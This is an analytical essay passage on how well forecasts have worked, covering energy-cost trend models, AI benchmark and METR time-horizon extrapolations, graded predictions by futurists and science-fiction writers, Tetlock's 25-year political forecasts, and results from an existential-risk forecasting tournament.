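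Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared trend models with surveys in which experts had given probability ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies, including nuclear power, solar modules and wind turbines. They made forecasts from the same period with four models, based on either time or deployment, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the actual cost. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies.

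Nearly all the methods underestimated progress, though, and for five of the six technologies the middle estimates were above the actual cost. Meng and colleagues suggest that new climate policies and market changes may explain this. Since all six outcomes are from 2019 and the same policies affected several of them, the study is closer to one or two independent tests than to six. It is decent evidence that experts' ranges were too narrow, but poor evidence that trend forecasts are generally too pessimistic, given that Farmer and Lafond found them slightly too optimistic.

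Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customized. Researchers then use past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast the new technology's cost will fall. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The method may look more accurate than it is, because this backtest used technologies that were already known to have succeeded.

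### Extending AI trends

Trend forecasting has had at least one clear success in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig extended the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this an exception among mostly ineffective AI forecasts. Russell and Norvig had 30 years of data and were predicting only two years ahead. Extending today's general measures of AI to 2045 means predicting over a longer period than the data covers.

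The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out steps toward an answer before giving it. Between then and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the index, and a straight line through their scores rises by 14 points a year. Epoch extended this line to November 9, 2026, where it reaches about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. That score is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line.

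One result like that doesn't refute the trend, but thirteen models are also limited evidence for it. In a random walk with drift, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last values, so the models in between don't make it more precise. Only a longer period would, and these models span less than two years. With m = 2, the formula gives an error variance of 60σ² for a forecast ten years ahead, three times as much as with ten years of data. Epoch's published range leaves out most of this uncertainty because it assumes that models scatter around a fixed line and that shocks don't accumulate.

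The bigger danger is a change in the trend itself. Before reasoning models, record scores on the index rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that older trend gives about 146 for November 2026 and reaches 174 only in early 2031. In a separate analysis with data back to 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The date and size of the break therefore depend on the method.

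Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a small backtest that compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, and they imply very different futures. Epoch also divided the models into these two groups after reasoning models existed, an advantage no forecaster had in 2023. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

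#### Why not fit an S-curve?

Exponential growth has to end eventually, and an S-curve models this by leveling off at a ceiling, but that ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is already visible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects an S-curve for AI time horizons for a related reason. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

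Wagenvoort's own method gives ranges that better reflect the uncertainty, and they were well calibrated in backtests on 120 growth histories. But he kept only histories that included a complete S-curve, another filter that nobody can apply in advance. The ranges are also very wide. The 90% range for solar generation in 2050 runs from 13,000 to 470,000 TWh a year, a factor of 36.

A long exponential can also consist of many S-curves, with a new technique taking over as the last one levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the history of computer chips this way. Reasoning models may have started a new curve for AI. If so, a forecast for 2040 depends on how often new techniques arrive, and the index contains one or two examples of such an arrival.

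#### Units, ceilings and the choice of starting year

A dollar per watt means much the same in 1990 and 2020, but a point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. The scores also change when Epoch re-estimates them. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while Epoch's September data give 162.5. That 1.5-point difference is about a quarter of the gap between the trend and the November record, so a forecaster should state which version of the index will be used to judge the forecast.

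METR's time horizon is at least measured in hours of human work. In January 2026, METR replaced some of its tasks and published new estimates (METR 2026). The highest-scoring model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. The table projects that figure two years ahead, using trends that start in different years.

| Trend fitted to models from | Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2027 |
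|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 196 days | about 70 hours |
| 2023 on | 131 days | about 250 hours |
| 2024 on | 89 days | about 1,600 hours |

The results range from less than two weeks to about nine months of full-time work. Each starting year is defensible, since the earliest gives the trend with the most data and the latest gives the most up-to-date one. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

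Equal multiples of an AI time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress in what models can do could thus speed up or slow down while the doubling time stays constant.

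Errors in the human completion times are less of a problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, a shift that large would move the date of a milestone by about five months.

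Ceilings on task difficulty are a bigger problem. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that the estimate for it ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In November 2026 it added much longer tasks. To judge a forecast made on the old scale, someone now has to join the two series, and the January revision showed that this can change the slope.

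The new tasks also include some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even though progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's internal data, he found that the length of real work tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, but the objection is sound, because a trend on coding tests can continue unchanged while a forecast about jobs or research that relies on it fails.

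#### Trends that someone has to pay for

AI forecasters face a choice like the one between Moore's and Wright's laws. They can extend a capability trend or, as Whitfill and colleagues did, derive progress from compute. The two methods give the same forecast until growth in compute slows. No AI series so far includes a long slowdown in investment that would show which method is more accurate.

Recent growth in spending can't last for decades. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion in one year would spend over $10 trillion five years later. Someone who extends a capability trend to 2045 needs a reason to think the trend will outlast the growth in spending that helped produce it.

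An AI version of Wright's law would handle this more explicitly, but nobody has settled what to count as experience, which could be training compute, research spending or the number of experiments. *The structure of technological learning* reports that, for devices that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible learning models give materially different cost projections even at the same learning rate. AI forecasters have at least as much freedom in choosing a learning model.

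AI's own contribution to research is another complication. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

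The result also depends on which AI models a forecaster includes. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, while Anthropic's unreleased models make a continuing acceleration more plausible. Outside forecasters normally see only the public models. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, both the old trend and a forecast based on compute alone will underestimate progress. If investment slows first, the recent trend will overestimate it.

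## Old long-range predictions graded afterwards

Unlike the researchers who tested forecasting rules in those backtests, people who published predictions decades ago had to risk their reputations before the outcome was known. Grading their predictions should be a fairer test of long-range forecasting, as long as someone can decide which ones came true.

### Hit rates from 14% to 76%

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). In a 2012 study for the US Department of Defense, Carie Mullins, an analyst at The Tauri Group, graded forecasts from academic, industry and government documents. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and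 What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the study in detail. Mullins also co-wrote the journal article from that project, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) draws on five sources, including a novel, for predictions made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020.

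| Study | Predictions graded | Horizon | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Eight experts | About 45% right |
| Mullins; Fye and colleagues | 1,055 in Mullins's report | Mostly up to 20 years | The project's analysts | 38–39% right up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Ten US Army scientists | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

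The 14% and the 76% measure different things. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted year. Suppose someone predicted in 1999 that armies would have a laser-guided tank shell in 2020, a horizon of 21 years. The shell had to appear between about 2014 and 2026. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would have failed. Kott and Perconti's graders would have called the same forecast entirely true, because they only asked whether the technology existed by 2020. It could exist anywhere in the world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use.

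Kott and Perconti also edited the predictions before grading them. They dropped statements that were too vague, which probably raised the average grade. They also cut caveats, which penalized careful forecasters by turning "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" into "X will be available".

Some of the 81 predictions contradict each other. One is that combat aircraft will carry lasers that can destroy other aircraft, while another is that no ground or air platforms will have laser weapons. Two predictions about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. These four are among only nine predictions about weapons fired at visible targets, so that category could hardly have scored above 7/9, or 0.78. It scored 0.50, the lowest of the seven categories.

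A much smaller study, which Kott and Perconti summarize, got a similar result over 30 years. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Mullins's project also tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, or had short rather than long horizons. Expert judgment produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. An expert could therefore correctly predict a technology and still fail by Fye's rule because the technology arrived too late.

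### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. The 38 predictions about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies averaged 0.65. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than the rest in Mullins's data.

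Albright's explanation is that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This fits the backtests, where costs that had been falling usually kept falling. But the three results are less independent than they look. They all draw on the half-century of chip improvements that Moore's law describes, so forecasts of cheap computing made in 1967 and 1996 relied on the same trend.

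The gap Kott and Perconti found between information and physical predictions is statistically significant, though its size depends on whether half-true predictions count as successes. If they do, 95% of the information predictions and 70% of the physical ones succeeded. If they don't, the figures are 84% and 63%. The significance tests also assume that the predictions are independent, which is doubtful for several predictions about drones or guided missiles.

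### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

The panel rated cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes among the best predictions on the 1967 list. It rated months-long human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. Whether 45% is a good score depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true.

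He has a good argument for this reading. Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. If they gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.45

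Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

It's still an interpretation. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book didn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Much of it consists of "surprise-free projections", which are close to snapshot forecasts because they extend current trends and leave out crises. They warned that such a projection might be more probable than any of 999 alternatives and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. It would be unfair to score those projections as unconditional forecasts, but fairer to score the list of 100 that way, because Kahn and Wiener called its contents "very likely".

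Albright's cutoff was also rather strict. The eight panelists rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 for "Okay" and 3 for "Not Yet", and a forecast counted as accurate only if its average was 2 or lower. A forecast could therefore fail even if seven of the eight panelists thought it had come true, since seven ratings of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" average 2.125.

### Three science-fiction writers

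Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common objection is that people are bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and discussed the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He chose these writers because they are famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb graded only predictions from their nonfiction, and could collect only about a third of that nonfiction. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

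| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, without ambiguous ones | Share right among difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

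Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He concludes that people who put in little effort still got many nonobvious predictions right, so more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. But the results are less certain than they look in the table. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 were difficult, dated and purely about technology, and of those 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. Asimov's predictions about technology alone were 73% right if the ambiguous ones are left out, but 48% right if they count as failures.

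The last column is odd because difficult predictions should come true less often, but Asimov's and Clarke's came true slightly more often. One possible reason is that the graders knew the outcomes. The top rating on Arb's difficulty scale was "prescient, no trend to go off", which is hard to give to a prediction you know failed. Heinlein's 1 out of 17 doesn't fit this pattern, so hindsight can't be the full explanation.

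Dan Luu, a software engineer, came to a much harsher conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many of their predictions were too vague or too far in the future to grade. Of the three futurists he could score, Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had claimed 86% for Kurzweil, citing the same Wikipedia list of predictions that Luu graded.

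Luu thinks most of these futurists applied one big idea to subjects they barely understood. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil was extrapolating from a rate that was already too high.

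Luu also discusses people with deep knowledge of their field who did much better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He admits that he picked them from memory, so they are weak evidence that expertise was the cause. Yegge was also mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they address different questions. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, and a 45% hit rate is decent evidence that some can. Luu asks whose predictions to rely on. Even Asimov's record isn't much use for that, since a reader in 1964 couldn't have told which half of his predictions to believe.

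### One prediction, two fair graders

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this incorrect, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post called the grade debatable.

One grader could say Heinlein was right, because Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, twelve years after the prediction, and people walked on the Moon in 1969. Another could reply that "we" will have space travel when people in general can use it, as they use air travel. By 1999 only a few hundred people had been to space, nearly all professional astronauts, so on that reading Heinlein was wrong. Both graders know the same history and read the sentence honestly, so more research wouldn't settle the matter, as with the 1964 forecast of "wide access" to stored data.

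Even a forecast with a precise number can be open to dispute. One forecast made in 1980 was that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 3% lower, and nobody had decided beforehand how large an error would still count as correct.

The choice of grading rule can affect the results more than any single case does. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions as written, but would have given him 7 or 8 for getting the direction right. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model regrade predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. Its grades matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring its grades closer to Arb's.

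### What a hit rate leaves out

A forecaster who gets 90% of easy predictions right and 20% of hard ones will score 69% if 70% of the predictions are easy, but 41% if only 30% are. Without a measure of difficulty, nobody can tell whether Kott and Perconti's forecasters were better than Kahn and Wiener or just predicted easier things. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets, which Luu attributes mostly to waiting for other people to offer rash ones. That takes good judgment, but it doesn't produce forecasts of big changes.

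A benchmark forecast would help in grading old predictions, but they rarely come with one. Mullins compared the forecasts she studied with random guesses and found that six of eight methods did better. Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing. A random guess is right half the time on a question with two possible answers, but it isn't clear what a random guess would be for "robots will do this job by 2010".

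Famous successes are also a biased sample. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions by flipping a coin, about 11 of them will get at least nine right, and later readers will mostly hear about those 11. Karnofsky reduced this problem by choosing writers who were famous for something other than accurate predictions. Kahn and Wiener's list is also fairly safe from this bias, because the book was well known before anyone could check its predictions.

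Kott and Perconti think a more serious gap is that they didn't count important technologies that nobody predicted. A set of forecasts could therefore score 100% and still miss a decisive weapon.

Most old predictions also lack probabilities. Karnofsky chose not to ask Arb to estimate how confident the three writers were, because he cared more about whether their predictions were interesting and sometimes right. That is reasonable for his purpose, but without probabilities nobody can calculate a Brier score or check the writers' calibration.

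### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

One study avoids most of these problems because the researchers planned the scoring in advance. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for the probability of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasts' scores.

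The 13 forecasters of 1988 and the 34 of 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged where borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of succeeding. They compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists and with two benchmark forecasts. One benchmark always gave a 0% chance of change, and the other gave every case the base rate, which Tetlock and colleagues took from what happened in the years after the forecasts.

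| Brier score, 25 years ahead | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Experts beat simple base rates clearly on nuclear weapons and narrowly on borders. On nuclear weapons, the skill formula gives specialists a score of about 0.5 against the base rate and generalists about 0.2. On borders, both groups score about 0.1, and specialist knowledge gave no advantage. At five years, even the nuclear specialists only tied with the base rate, because almost nothing had changed yet.

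The base rate is a tougher benchmark than usual in one way, because it uses the number of countries that tested a bomb by 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. But it is also crude, because it gives Sweden the same chance as Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce the experts' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons program and feels that its existence is threatened. The study doesn't include a benchmark built on those questions, though one would have been much harder to beat.

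The evidence on nuclear weapons also rests on very few events. Five of the 42 country questions ended in a change within 25 years, but they involve only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because both panels judged Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested in the same year, Pakistan in response to India, so there are about two separate episodes. Tetlock and colleagues' significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

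Still, the specialists were selective about where they predicted bombs. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists did this while spending only about a minute on each country and using a scale that made them choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events.

On another question, a single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but twenty-five years without one is weak evidence about which group had the better estimate of such a rare disaster.

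### Is the record too thin?

After going through most of the older studies, Muehlhauser concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that it is hard to learn much from them about whether long-range forecasting works. He cites vague wording, missing probabilities and missing benchmarks, and adds that forecasters often had little reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Some outcomes are also surprisingly hard to look up. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the sources graders found for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Because none of the studies assigned methods to forecasters at random, a difference between methods may actually come from differences between the forecasters or their topics.

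A 45% hit rate could reflect great skill on hard questions or no skill on easy ones, so it doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, Mullins (2018), which set out to check at least 400 more long-term forecasts, and he found its results difficult to learn from for some of the same reasons.

In later work, Arb's grading adds difficulty ratings and a sample not chosen for its accuracy, but it still has no probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues' study adds more: precise questions, stated probabilities, benchmarks, and experts and generalists answering the same questions. Muehlhauser updated his article in 2023 to point to it. The study's results contradict the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they cover only two political subjects and a few dozen forecasters, and specialists had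 an advantage in only one of the two subjects. None of the questions was about how fast a technology would improve. If a similar study of technology began today, its first 25-year results would come in 2051.

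## Forecasting tournaments and the link from short-run to long-run accuracy

Tournaments are good at finding people who forecast well over short horizons, but there is much less evidence that the skill extends to long ones. If it does, a tournament could use questions about the next year to find the best forecasters, and governments could then ask them about 2050 or 2100 without waiting until 2051 to learn who forecasts well over long horizons.

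### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. Most questions were about politics and economics and resolved within a year. After each year the project picked roughly the top 2% of its forecasters by Brier score, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. They mostly stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

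In 2015, Mellers and her colleagues estimated that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but anyone who relied on a superforecaster's 2022 estimate for 2100 was assuming that the skill persists at a horizon almost 100 times as long as 300 days.

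### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to test whether people who are accurate about the near future are also accurate about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions were about the next two years, and others ran to 2050 or 2100. Participants also tried to change each other's minds, and the institute offered them money for doing so.

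The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction by then at 6%. The median superforecaster's figures were 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The format may have been partly responsible. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was hard to remember.

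By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, QuALITY for reading long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

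| Probability given to the actual outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen.

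By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In these examples, the experts expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A tournament with more AI questions and fewer climate questions might have made the experts look better. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

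Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple benchmarks, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these benchmarks do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it didn't beat "the trend continues".

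A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which shows only that the participants were more skilled than people with less practice or knowledge. A government that wanted forecasts for 2024 could have done about as well by extending the trends.

### Accuracy in 2024 and beliefs about 2100

The institute then split the participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

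This finding shows what people with accurate short-run forecasts believe about long-run risk. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so we don't know whether short-run skill carries over to them. If the most accurate quarter of participants had given much lower risks than the rest, readers would have had some reason to prefer the lower figures. But they didn't, so readers can't use the participants' track records to choose between 1% and 6%.

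The data could also easily hide a real connection. A score on 38 questions is part skill and part luck, and luck weakens any correlation with skill:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would probably have missed the link. The real margin of error is wider, because the scores of everyone who expected fast AI progress move in the same direction after a surprise such as the Olympiad result.

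The narrow range of skill also makes a connection harder to find. The institute had recruited people for their forecasting record or expertise. Even if accuracy and beliefs about risk are correlated in the general population, the correlation may not show up among people who are all fairly accurate.

More questions of the same kind would reduce the noise but might not settle the disagreement. The tournament's original report compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found that they largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups make the same forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

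The gap between experts and superforecasters may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

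Even the format of a question can greatly affect estimates of low probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 1,000.

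### What the 2030 questions can add

More questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The institute can then check directly whether the forecasters who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. Some of these questions cover the same quantities as earlier ones, including the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, so the institute can compare errors about each quantity at two horizons. Others cover global temperature, spending on computer research and the share of people in the labor force.

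On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, which is almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

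A correlation between accuracy in 2024 and in 2030 could reflect one correct belief about AI rather than general forecasting skill. People who expected rapid AI progress did well on the first AI questions, and they will do well again if progress stays rapid. It would be stronger evidence of general skill if people who did well on AI questions by 2025 also did well on pandemic questions by 2030.

Even then, the test would cover eight years, while the extinction forecasts cover 78. The questions for 2050 would help more. Tetlock's study of 25-year forecasts is encouraging about some slow-moving political subjects, but it didn't test whether people's short-run scores on other topics predicted their long-run scores.

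### Probabilities without a record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say that a government has to justify restrictions on people's freedom to those people, and that a probability can't justify a restriction unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They don't object to forecasting such risks as research.

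A forecast probability usually comes from a reference class, a set of similar past events that supplies a base rate. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Before 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

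A good theory can replace a reference class. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from the size and energy of the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and the politics around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record doesn't justify trusting a forecast here either. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting one doesn't imply skill at predicting the other. They also argue that overestimating the probability of rare events hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1,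 it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

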